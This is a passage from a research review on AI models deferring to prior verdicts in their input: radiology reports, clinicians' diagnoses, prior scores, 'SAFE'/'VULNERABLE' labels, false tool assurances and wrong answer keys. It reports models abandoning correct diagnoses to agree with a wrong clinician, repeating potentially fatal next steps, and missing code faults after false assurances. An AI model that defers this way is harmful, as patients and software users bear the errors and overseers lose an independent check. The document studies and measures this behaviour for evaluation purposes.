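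The paper is less clear about what the text was. It calls the text the patient's "clinical indication/history", which normally means the reason for ordering the scan, but elsewhere describes it as a radiology report with findings and an interpretation. Only such a report contains a verdict on the X-ray. In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) did put the radiology reports into the prompt, and six open models showed the same dependence on text. This dependence also appeared on 2,000 eye scans that came with clinical notes.

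The text in the later study probably included some of the radiologist's findings, since a bare reason for ordering a scan would hardly reveal the result 83% of the time. It probably wasn't the complete report from which the label came, because a model as capable as GPT-5 should then have found the answer more often. The experiment clearly shows that text dominated the image, but it is a less exact measure of deference to a radiologist's verdict.

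The labels again came from reports, which inflates some of the scores. If the text contained part of the report, the text-only score partly measures how well a model can find the answer in the text. The gap between 83% for text and 67% for images is therefore weak evidence of which is more informative. But wrong labels cannot explain the fall to 18%. Even if one label in ten was wrong, a model that read every X-ray perfectly and ignored the text would have scored 90% in the same test.

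The fall to 18% also does not prove that GPT-5 reasoned badly. The text it was given was right 83% of the time, and its own reading of the X-ray was right 67% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, always following the text is therefore the most accurate policy. That policy scores 83% on ordinary cases and 17% when an experimenter makes the text point the wrong way every time, close to GPT-5's 18%.

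However, there is some evidence that GPT-5 was not weighing the text against the image. It scored 83% on ordinary cases both with and without the X-ray. A model that trusted its own reading of the clearest X-rays, or used them where the text was vague, should have scored higher with them, though labels taken from the text would hide part of the gain.

GPT-5 did not follow every piece of medical text it received. Restrepo and colleagues also added up to five invented older reports, which were normal when the current X-ray was abnormal and vice versa. One was on an earlier chest X-ray, and the others were on scans of other body parts, such as the brain, knee and wrist. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA 1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. The input still included the matching text on the current X-ray, so the better models may have recognized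 which text to follow.

### A test with labels from the image

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a later benchmark, avoids the problem of labels taken from reports. A radiologist checked the main finding on each of its 240 X-rays and overruled the collection's label in 26 of them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to pick the right finding from a list of 12. They did this first in a *blind condition*, a test run in which the model sees the evidence but no prior verdict, and then with the same X-ray and a preliminary note that named a wrong but plausible finding.

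On average, the models changed 78.1% of their correct answers from the blind condition when they saw the note, and 85.3% of the new answers matched the finding in the note. When the ten models are pooled, the *induced-error rate*, which is the share of correct answers from the blind condition that changed to the note's wrong finding, is about 65%.

The direction of these changes is stronger evidence of copying than their number. These models were unstable in general, and changed 13% of their correct answers even when the note was correct. But a model that switched at random to one of the 11 wrong findings would choose the one in the note about 9% of the time.

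Unlike the misleading notes, misleading images confused the models without leading them to a particular answer. Lee and colleagues showed the models an earlier X-ray from a different patient, or drew an arrow pointing to the wrong place. The arrow overturned 62% of correct answers, but only 17% of the new answers were the finding it was meant to suggest. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because nobody checked that the images suggested the wrong finding as clearly as the notes did.

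A misleading earlier report overturned 61% of correct answers and a misleading reason for ordering the scan overturned 46%, both smaller shares than the note overturned. So text can change a model's answer even when it contains no verdict on the current X-ray, which makes the uncertainty about the text in the GPT-5 experiment somewhat less important.

The benchmark's main weakness is that the models were bad at the task. From the image alone, they were right between 8% and 36% of the time, and guessing would give 8%. Some of the correct answers that the note overturned must therefore have been lucky guesses, which there is no good reason for a model to keep. GPT-5.5 was right 30% of the time from the image alone, 71% with a correct note and 11% with a misleading one. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not express doubt or point out that the note conflicted with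 the image.

### Reading X-rays with nothing to copy

Models have also read images poorly outside that benchmark. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested how models use X-rays when there is no report to follow. The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions and, for most of them, swapped the X-ray for another patient's with the opposite label. A model that read X-rays perfectly would change its answer after every such swap. Three of the five vision-language models responded to the finding, but they changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had first got right. A fourth, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 14% when it had the same label, so its changes had little to do with the finding. The fifth, LLaVA-Med-7B, always answers yes.

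A language model that received the questions without the images scored 55%, which was better than two of the models that had the X-rays. On the part of the test where the finding was always present, it scored 92% because it answered yes to nearly every question. Two radiologists who read 200 of the cases scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

These results make the experiments with reports harder to interpret. A model may follow the report because it gives too much weight to text or because it interprets the X-ray poorly, and both produce the same answer. In the second case, removing the report would make the model's answer more independent, but the answer would still be unreliable.

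### A clinician's reasoning beside a written case

Language models are much better at diagnosing from a written description. Lopez and colleagues took 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cut them off before the doctors began to discuss the diagnosis, and gave them to eight models in a total of 21 variants, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each variant produced a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, 20 times per case. It did this from the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning beside it, and then with misleading reasoning. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

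Adding the expert's reasoning put the right diagnosis on the model's list more often in all 21 variants, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. But the expert's list always included the right diagnosis, so a model that copied the whole list would have scored 100%. The model clearly did some copying. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20% to 54%. Lopez and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better reasoning.

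Misleading reasoning lowered the inclusion of the right diagnosis by an average of only 5.4 points, with large differences between models.

| Model | Change with misleading reasoning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | −11.7 |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, at higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
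| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

For seven of the 21 variants, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The drop was smaller with more reasoning in GPT-5 and Qwen3, but more reasoning made no consistent difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The average is small partly because the misleading reasoning was mild. Lopez and colleagues deleted only the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The text contained no claim that the right diagnosis was wrong. A model could copy the remaining diagnoses, add the right one and still get full marks.

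### The same effect with practising doctors

The expert opinions in that experiment came from published discussions, which are more polished than what a doctor types into a chatbot. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, recorded how 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The others wrote down their diagnoses first, then pasted them into the system with the case. In both groups, the system had instructions to form an independent opinion.

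Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources such as reference works. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 87%.

After the trial, Everett and colleagues checked 58 of the cases to see how often all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's supposedly independent list. This happened in 48% of the cases where the AI had seen the doctor's answers and in 3% of those where it had not. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. But doctors in the AI-first group could see the AI's list before writing their own, which should, if anything, have increased the overlap in that group.

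Lopez and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully, using answers that doctors had submitted in the trial. They ran GPT-4o on the same cases with and without the doctor's answers. The share of its lists that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses was 8% without those answers and 79% with them.

The trial can't show whether this copying hurt anyone's performance. After consulting the AI, doctors in the second group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on these two parts. That opinion may have been more useful to them because the AI had not seen theirs, but they may also have been more willing to adopt a good answer before committing to their own.

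### Repeating harmful advice

A model can keep the right diagnosis on its list and still recommend something dangerous. In the misleading condition, the next steps that Lopez and colleagues gave the models included 246 that clinicians had rated as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. Averaged over the 21 variants, the models repeated these steps as follows:

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
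|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58% | 22% |
| Moderate | 55% | 23% |
| Severe | 41% | 10% |
| Death | 32% | 5% |

The first column shows what a model might do if many doctors consulted it about the same case, and the second shows what it usually does. The models were less likely to repeat the most dangerous advice, but the rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

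These percentages overstate copying, because they may include steps that a model would have recommended anyway. The clinician's input raised the share of the harmful steps that appeared in GPT-4o's average answer by 34 percentage points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was at most half a point. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recommended harmful steps, but the clinician's suggestions had almost no effect on this.

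### When the clinician argues back

The misleading lists only left out the right diagnosis. In another experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a single final diagnosis, and the simulated clinician then openly disagreed with it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model's choice was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the clinician's diagnosis.

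| Model | When the clinician was right | When the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

The value of a second opinion depends on the ratio between the two columns, much as in Goldman's argument about followers. GPT-4o switched to the doctor's diagnosis almost regardless of whether it was correct, so a doctor would have learned practically nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning was about four times as likely to accept a correct diagnosis as a wrong one, which makes its agreement more informative, but it rejected nearly three quarters of the valid corrections. Qwen3 with reasoning switched even less often and was worse at distinguishing correct diagnoses from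 wrong ones. The ratios are only approximate, because one column comes from cases the model had got wrong and the other from cases it had got right.

Almost all the variants accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the case contradicted, though GPT-4o still accepted 79% of the diagnoses that only an inexperienced doctor would consider. The effect of giving reasons varied between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up the right diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 17% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up the right diagnosis in 43% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 74% when the clinician did not. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically when there is one, but treat a bare assertion as an expert's judgment. They did not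 test this explanation.

### Why the damage is greater with images

GPT-5 lost 65 percentage points when given conflicting text in the X-ray experiment, but only 2 to 10 points when given a misleading clinician's list on written cases. Much of this gap probably arose because the text beside the X-ray supported the opposite answer, whereas the clinician's list only omitted the right one. When the clinician in the written cases argued for a specific wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 46% of its correct diagnoses, and GPT-4o abandoned nearly all of its own.

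The form of the answer also matters, because a model that adopts a wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question can't also give the right one, whereas a list of up to seven diagnoses can include both. Lopez and colleagues also counted how often the right diagnosis came first on the list, a place only one diagnosis can take. Misleading reasoning significantly reduced this rate in 13 of the 21 variants. It reduced how often the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the list in about as many, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation.

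Another difference is how well the models could do the task unaided. GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis in 76% to 83% of the written cases, with a very large number of diseases to choose from. From the X-ray alone, it was right 67% of the time on a question where guessing would be right half the time. A model that reads the evidence poorly on its own has more reason to defer to a doctor's finding, and loses less accuracy when it does.

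Models may also favour text over images even when they can read the image. Restrepo and colleagues point out that models are trained largely on text. Turning the evidence into text might therefore help, but it is not enough for every model. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, a small language model received a report and written scores for what the X-ray showed. Without special training, it detected conflicts between the two at a rate close to chance.

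None of these studies separates a preference for text from poor image reading. Researchers could do so by giving a model the same finding both as an X-ray and as a written description, with the same wrong verdict beside each, and comparing only the cases that the model gets right in both forms without the verdict. The existing results suggest that somewhat better image reading is not enough to stop models from following wrong text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro read X-rays far better than Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5, which did no better than chance, but all four scored between 17% and 20% when the text was wrong. This is to be expected if the models defer because the text is usually more accurate than they are, since even the best of them was right only 68% of the time from the image and 83% from the text.

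## Scores, labels and tool reports shown to AI judges and code reviewers

AI judges mostly assess text, which language models read much better than X-rays. If models followed doctors' reports only because they could not read the images, an earlier score should have little effect on a judge given the whole text.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with 20 texts written by GPT-5.2: five summaries, five answers to code-review tasks, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5 under three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave the judges only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, they added that the text was a revision. In the third, they also added the attempt number and a "prior score". They drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, just below the 4 needed for acceptance, so it carried no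 information about the text. They did not tell the judges that the score was random or who had supposedly given it.

They used four randomness settings and made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text, condition and setting. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 produced a usable score. The table gives the difference between the third condition and the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance, in percentage points |
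|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The average score fell by more than chance would explain for seven of the eight judges, though only just for Gemma and the largest Llama model. For the two judges at the bottom, the change in acceptance could be due to chance. Model size was a poor guide to how far a judge moved, since the smallest of the three Llama models moved most and the middle one least. Scores also fell for texts originally scored between 3 and 4.5, so the drop was not merely due to good texts having more room to fall than rise.

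These judges anchored on the prior scores rather than copying them. When GPT-4.1 scored one of the summaries repeatedly, its average fell from 4.25 to 3.82 with prior scores averaging about 2.5 in view, which is roughly a quarter of the way toward those scores.

In one test, the presence of a prior score mattered much more than its size. GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 without extra information, 4.80 when the piece was presented as a revision, and 4.36 when a prior score was shown. The probability that its score would begin with a 4 rose from 7% to 100%, and was practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Every prior score in the experiment was a failing one, so the judge may have inferred from any of them that someone had rejected an earlier version, and marked the text down for that.

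This pattern may not be general. The size of the prior score did matter on the summary, where each extra point raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined three Llama models in the same way, and only the smallest showed a weak version of the pattern. The third condition also included the attempt number, which may account for some of the fall. None of the prior scores was high, so the experiment can't show whether praise would have raised the judges' scores as much as failure lowered them.

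### Wrong labels on real cases

A shift of half a point may not change any decision, so Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested judgments with a right answer. They took 441 cases from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of the cases correctly and 222 incorrectly.

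GPT-4.1 judged the 222 misclassified cases with and without the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 cases, the researchers added wrong labels themselves.

| GPT-4.1's answer | No earlier label | Wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on the 222 cases the classifier got wrong | 21.62% | 11.26% |
| Same as the classifier's wrong label, on those cases | 65.77% | 81.53% |
| Right, on the other 219 cases | 76.26% | 68.49% |
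| Same as the planted wrong label, on those cases | 11.42% | 18.72% |

On the first group, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's mistakes when it judged alone and 25 when it saw the label. On the second, it was right about 167 cases without a label, but it switched to the planted wrong label in 17 of them. This induced-error rate of about 10% is far below the roughly 65% in the chest X-ray benchmark with misleading notes.

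The second row shows why a blind condition is necessary. GPT-4.1 agreed with the classifier's mistakes 82% of the time when it saw the label and 66% of the time when it didn't, so the label accounts for only 16 percentage points. The two systems found many of the same cases difficult, or read the rules differently from the people who had labelled the cases.

Over all 441 cases, GPT-4.1 alone was right 215 times and the classifier 219 times, so neither was clearly more reliable. Deferring to the classifier would have barely changed GPT-4.1's overall accuracy, but it would have removed all 48 corrections.

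### Experts' scores for research papers

Those labels came from software or the experimenters. A few tests in research assessment used verdicts from people. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, used 98 papers in the health professions that specialists at a British university had scored from 1 to 4. They asked three language models to review the papers, first without the specialists' score and then with it in the prompt.

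However, the prompt attributed the specialists' score to SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, and told the judge to depart from it only if it found substantial evidence in the paper. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of that instruction and a human verdict labelled as a machine's.

The models' answers matched the specialists' more often when the models saw the score, in all seven settings that Preiss and Yang selected. The gains ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points, and the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, rose from 64% to 84% agreement. The gains alone don't show that the models read the papers any better, because the score they saw was also the one counted as correct, and copying it would have given them 100%.

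Preiss and Yang therefore also gave the models each paper with every possible score from 1 to 4. The models' final score matched the supplied one in 31.89% of cases. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, so the models matched it only slightly more often than chance. The models may have accepted scores close to their own and resisted distant ones, which could explain the large gains. Most of the specialists' scores were near 3, so the correct score was rarely far from the models' own.

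The written reviews suggest that the models often changed a score without finding the specialists' reasons for it. Reviews covered about 24% of the weaknesses the specialists had named when the supplied score brought an overly generous mark down to the right level, and about 20% when the mark stayed too high. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged which weaknesses matched. Still, a reviewer that had lowered its mark because it found the flaws should have mentioned many more of them.

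### Human peer reviews in the input

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, had GPT-4o act as a meta-reviewer, who reads a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply before recommending acceptance or rejection. They used 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference, and the human reviews of those papers. This time the model saw the verdicts presented as the reviewers' own.

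The researchers altered either the reviews or the paper and left everything else unchanged. In one test, they turned positive recommendations into "strong reject". In others, they removed essential details of the method, exaggerated the paper's claims, or added typing errors and disorder. The table shows the change in GPT-4o's overall score (from 1 to 10) for three ways of asking for the score.

| Change to the input | Overall score only | Conference template with brief reasons | Separate scores for each quality |
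|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' conclusion becomes "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.58 | −0.01 |
| Method details removed from the paper | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.09 |
| Paper's claims exaggerated | +0.34 | +0.47 | +0.08 |
| Errors and disorder added to the paper | +0.32 | +0.47 | +0.06 |

In the first two columns, the first row shows that the verdict had a large effect in the expected direction. That is not a fault in itself, because a meta-reviewer should take a strong rejection seriously. The other rows in those columns are more worrying, because GPT-4o rated the damaged papers slightly higher than the originals. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own prose, since they had used it to make the changes.

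The reviews probably did not distract GPT-4o from flaws it would otherwise have caught, since its overall score for the damaged papers fell by at most 0.07 even when it saw no reviews. In this respect, GPT-4o resembled the models that read X-rays poorly even without a report. The last column also gives a reason not to treat a verdict's influence as a fixed property of a model, since asking for separate scores almost eliminated it.

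Most experiments on school and university grading do not test whether AI judges repeat an earlier verdict. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave AI judges examples of marked work before they marked 55 physics essays. The examples cut the judges' average error from 13.42 to 3.16, which is less than the average difference of 6.84 between human markers. But the judges still could not rank the essays in the same order as the human marks. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, so there may have been little order to find. The examples seem to have taught the judges what marks are usual.

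Few experiments seem to have given an AI judge an essay together with a teacher's mark or note on that same essay, and marks on other essays are not prior verdicts. For now, the best guide to how a judge would treat such a mark or note is the work on research papers, though most of that work involved older models.

### "Safe" and "vulnerable" labels on code

AI reviewers often receive code along with the results of earlier automated checks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results change the reviewer's verdict. They asked eight models whether pieces of code were safe or vulnerable, meaning open to attack. Before showing the code, they told the model that an automated security analysis had marked it "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". They showed every piece of code with each label, so the labels carried no information.

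The main test used 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and 435 harmless counterparts. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions a model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. The table shows how much each rose when the label changed from "SAFE" to "VULNERABLE".

| Model | Recall, in percentage points | False alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
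| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Mistral 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |

The two columns are almost the same because the label changed how often the models flagged code, whether or not it was vulnerable. Suppose a model reviews 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions, and flags 60 of the vulnerable ones and 56 of the harmless ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 60 out of 116, or 52%. If a "VULNERABLE" label makes it flag 20 more of each, it flags 80 vulnerable functions and 76 harmless ones, and its precision is 51%. In the experiment, precision stayed between 49% and 55% whichever label the models were given.

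Shahriar and colleagues argue that even if a warning justifies a closer look, false alarms should not rise, because a closer look at harmless code would find nothing. In a related test, they told the models who had written the code. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when told that a senior security engineer had written them, and it identified the real fault in two of the nine.

Another, less damning explanation for the flat precision is that the models could barely tell the vulnerable functions from the harmless ones in the first place, so they had little to lose by following a label. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would have given a precision of 50%. The results for different kinds of vulnerability fit this explanation. The label shifted recall by about 20 points, on average, for faults that a model can find only by reasoning through the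 program, and by about 13 points for faults with a recognizable pattern.

GPT 5.2 and Mistral 3 shifted their answers in the opposite direction from the label. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerable functions after reading "VULNERABLE" than with no label, while "SAFE" hardly affected it. Its answer still depended on something other than the code, even though it wasn't copying the label. When Shahriar and colleagues instead stated whether the code had passed its security checks, GPT 5.2 barely reacted, but Mistral 3 followed the stated result, and its recall rose by 22 points.

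Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment provides some contrary evidence. A prior score lowered the judges' marks by about 0.3 points on average for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.047 for answers to code-review tasks. The experiment included only five code-review answers, so the smaller effect could easily be particular to them. The tasks also differed, since these judges rated the quality of a written answer, while Shahriar and colleagues' models had to find a fault in a program.

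### Assurances and alarms about particular lines

A label such as "VULNERABLE" gives a model nothing to check because it doesn't identify the fault. Real tools are usually more specific. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied notes from static analysis, in which software examines a program without running it. A note might identify the line where the program checks a number before using it to look up an item in a list.

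Liu and Gao built their own analyser and altered some of its notes. For vulnerable functions, they wrote false assurances that the missing check was there. For repaired functions, they wrote false alarms that the check added by the repair was missing. They compared each model's answers with those it gave when shown true notes about the same operations. The table shows the first four models they tested.

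| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes, then false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes, then false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75%, then 64% | 67%, then 79% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87%, then 90% | 37%, then 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro, with reasoning | 97%, then 83% | 29%, then 32% |
| Qwen-plus | 88%, then 87% | 31%, then 39% |

False assurances misled some of the models, while false alarms, if anything, helped them. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-pro are based on fewer than 30 functions in each column, but seven other models showed the same tendency overall. False assurances lowered the vulnerability detection rate of two of them, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 models.

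According to Liu and Gao, an alarm makes the model look at the line in question, where it finds the check and dismisses the alarm, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. In its answers, DeepSeek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it in a separate step to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances, so it could usually tell that an assurance was false but seldom checked.

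This result has limits. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6 flagged nearly everything and barely responded to either. The effect also varied in size between samples. Qwen-plus lost only 1 point to false assurances in the sample shown in the table, but 11 points in a later one. When Liu and Gao pooled each model's results from separate samples, DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus each lost about 8 points. DeepSeek-chat was also too sceptical of alarms, rejecting 45% of the true warnings when asked to check them.

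The asymmetry seems to conflict with Shahriar and colleagues' results, in which most models followed a "VULNERABLE" label. The difference may be that those models had no particular line to look at. In both experiments, an unfounded assurance could lead a model to miss a real fault. These studies tested verdicts from tools, not a human reviewer's approval. If models treat an approval as they treat a tool's assurance, they are least likely to check the code when someone has wrongly approved it, which is when a second reviewer is most useful.

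### Wrong answers in the answer key

AI judges do not always accept what they are given. In tests of factual knowledge, a judge often marks answers against a reference answer that counts as correct. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones, without naming a source for them, and measured how often 13 judges marked in line with the reference they received. These are the results for five judges on science questions, where the wrong reference was either a random answer of the same type or a plausible mistake.

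| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 98% |

With the correct reference, all five judges scored between 85% and 99%. With a wrong reference, a judge that relied only on its own knowledge would score 0%, and a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. In many of the failures, the judge rejected an answer that matched the wrong reference.

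The judges resisted the reference most when they were likely to be sure of the facts. They departed from it more often when it named a famous person than an obscure one, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. When the new reference matched what the judge believed, the problem disappeared. This is consistent with an earlier verdict having less influence on a model that already has a firm answer.

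Lee and colleagues count this resistance as a failure because the judges were instructed to mark by the reference. Someone who wanted to find mistakes in the answer key would see it as a strength. GPT-5 followed the instructions best, losing at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Its grades would therefore have repeated nearly every mistake in the key. It may well have detected many of those mistakes, but it had no way to report them because it could only mark an answer as correct or incorrect.

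### Good judges with an incomplete record

Several of these experiments do not show whether the models followed a verdict because they could not do the task themselves. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, chose a task that strong models do well. The judge had to decide whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had already replaced. It saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, which were usually enough to decide.

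In some runs, the judge also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. The researchers had removed half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". In another version, they presented the same line as an unverified note from an automated tagger. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the record | With the same line as an unverified note |
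|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 |

Gemini could find nearly all of these errors but missed nearly all of them once it had the record, so poor reading cannot explain the misses. The judges also caught fewer errors with a true record, whose line stated only that no replacement was recorded, than with the documents alone.

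The judges had some reason to trust the record. When it was complete, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations and wrongly objected to fewer standards that were still valid. But a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48. With the incomplete record, every judge caught fewer than it did with no record. Like the model that defers to the doctor, these judges added least when their source was wrong.

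### Human and machine sources

Shah and colleagues' last column shows that the description of a source can matter a great deal. Describing the record as an unverified note restored most or all of the lost catches for three of the four judges, though the evidence for Claude is weaker because it had lost only eight. However, the judges did not become better at weighing the record against the documents. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of 48 valid standards with the official-looking record but to 10 with the unverified note, about as many as with the documents alone. The new description seems to have made it disregard the line, whether right or wrong.

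The original heading described the line as the result of a record lookup, which is not really a human opinion, so this does not compare a person with a machine. The new heading changed both the source and its reliability, so a judge might distrust a note because it comes from an automated tagger or because nobody has verified it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a text fell from 95% to 15% when only its stated source changed. This fits the earlier finding that models follow a false claim more often when its source looks credible. Results from one kind of source may therefore not carry over to another. Shahriar and colleagues' labels and Liu and Gao's notes came from software. Kapetanovic and colleagues' scores had no named source, and Preiss and Yang attributed the specialists' scores to a machine. Only Li and colleagues presented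 the verdicts as coming from human reviewers.

None of these experiments presents the same verdict once as a person's and once as a machine's. Comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of the verdict's source, because they also differ in the models, the tasks and the wording of the verdict. Researchers could easily test this effect directly by attaching the same wrong label to the same code, attributing it to a senior engineer in one run and to a scanner in another, and describing both as equally reliable.

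## Tests that separate copying from checking

To find out whether a model copies verdicts, researchers have to run it several times on the same cases, changing one thing at a time. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's yes-or-no verdict on whether a lung has collapsed. The hospital also knows the right answer for each from another source, such as a CT scan taken within the same hour.

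In the first run, the blind condition, the hospital gives the model only the X-rays to measure how well it reads them unaided. The hospital then runs the model on the same X-rays twice more, once with the verdict "collapse" beside each one and once with "no collapse". Next, it keeps the verdict and replaces each X-ray with one whose correct answer is the opposite. Finally, it repeats one of the runs unchanged to see how many answers change by chance.

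### How much answers change by chance

A model's answers can vary between runs even when its *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero. On average, 6.4% of its verdicts differed between runs, and all of the variation came from ten closely matched pairs. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) repeated a run on 60 medical exam questions. Three answers changed, or five when a blank square replaced the medical image.

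With that much noise, an evidence effect of 1% or 2% would be indistinguishable from chance. But when Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues repeated a run of MedGemma-27B on 3,199 X-rays, only one result changed, so the small effects they measured were real. Noise therefore has to be measured separately for each model and setting. According to earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a judge at a temperature of 1 may repeat its verdict only 70% of the time. Majority votes help, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 votes to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability.

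Random variation is most misleading when researchers select cases by the model's first answer. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers had wrongly rejected a correct program 167 times. On a second try with the same prompt, they accepted it in 28 of those cases. If someone had added the note "this code is fine" before the second try, it might have seemed to cause all 28 changes. The reverse happens with correct answers from the blind condition, since some were lucky and will turn wrong on any rerun. Researchers can account for both effects by repeating the blind run and counting how many of the same answers change with no verdict shown.

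### Five measures

Let A(e, v) be the model's answer when it sees evidence e and verdict v, and let A(e) be its blind answer, given without seeing a verdict. Let t be the truth, v′ a different verdict, and e′ evidence that calls for a different answer.

| Measure | Cases counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict effect | A(e, v) ≠ A(e, v′) | all cases |
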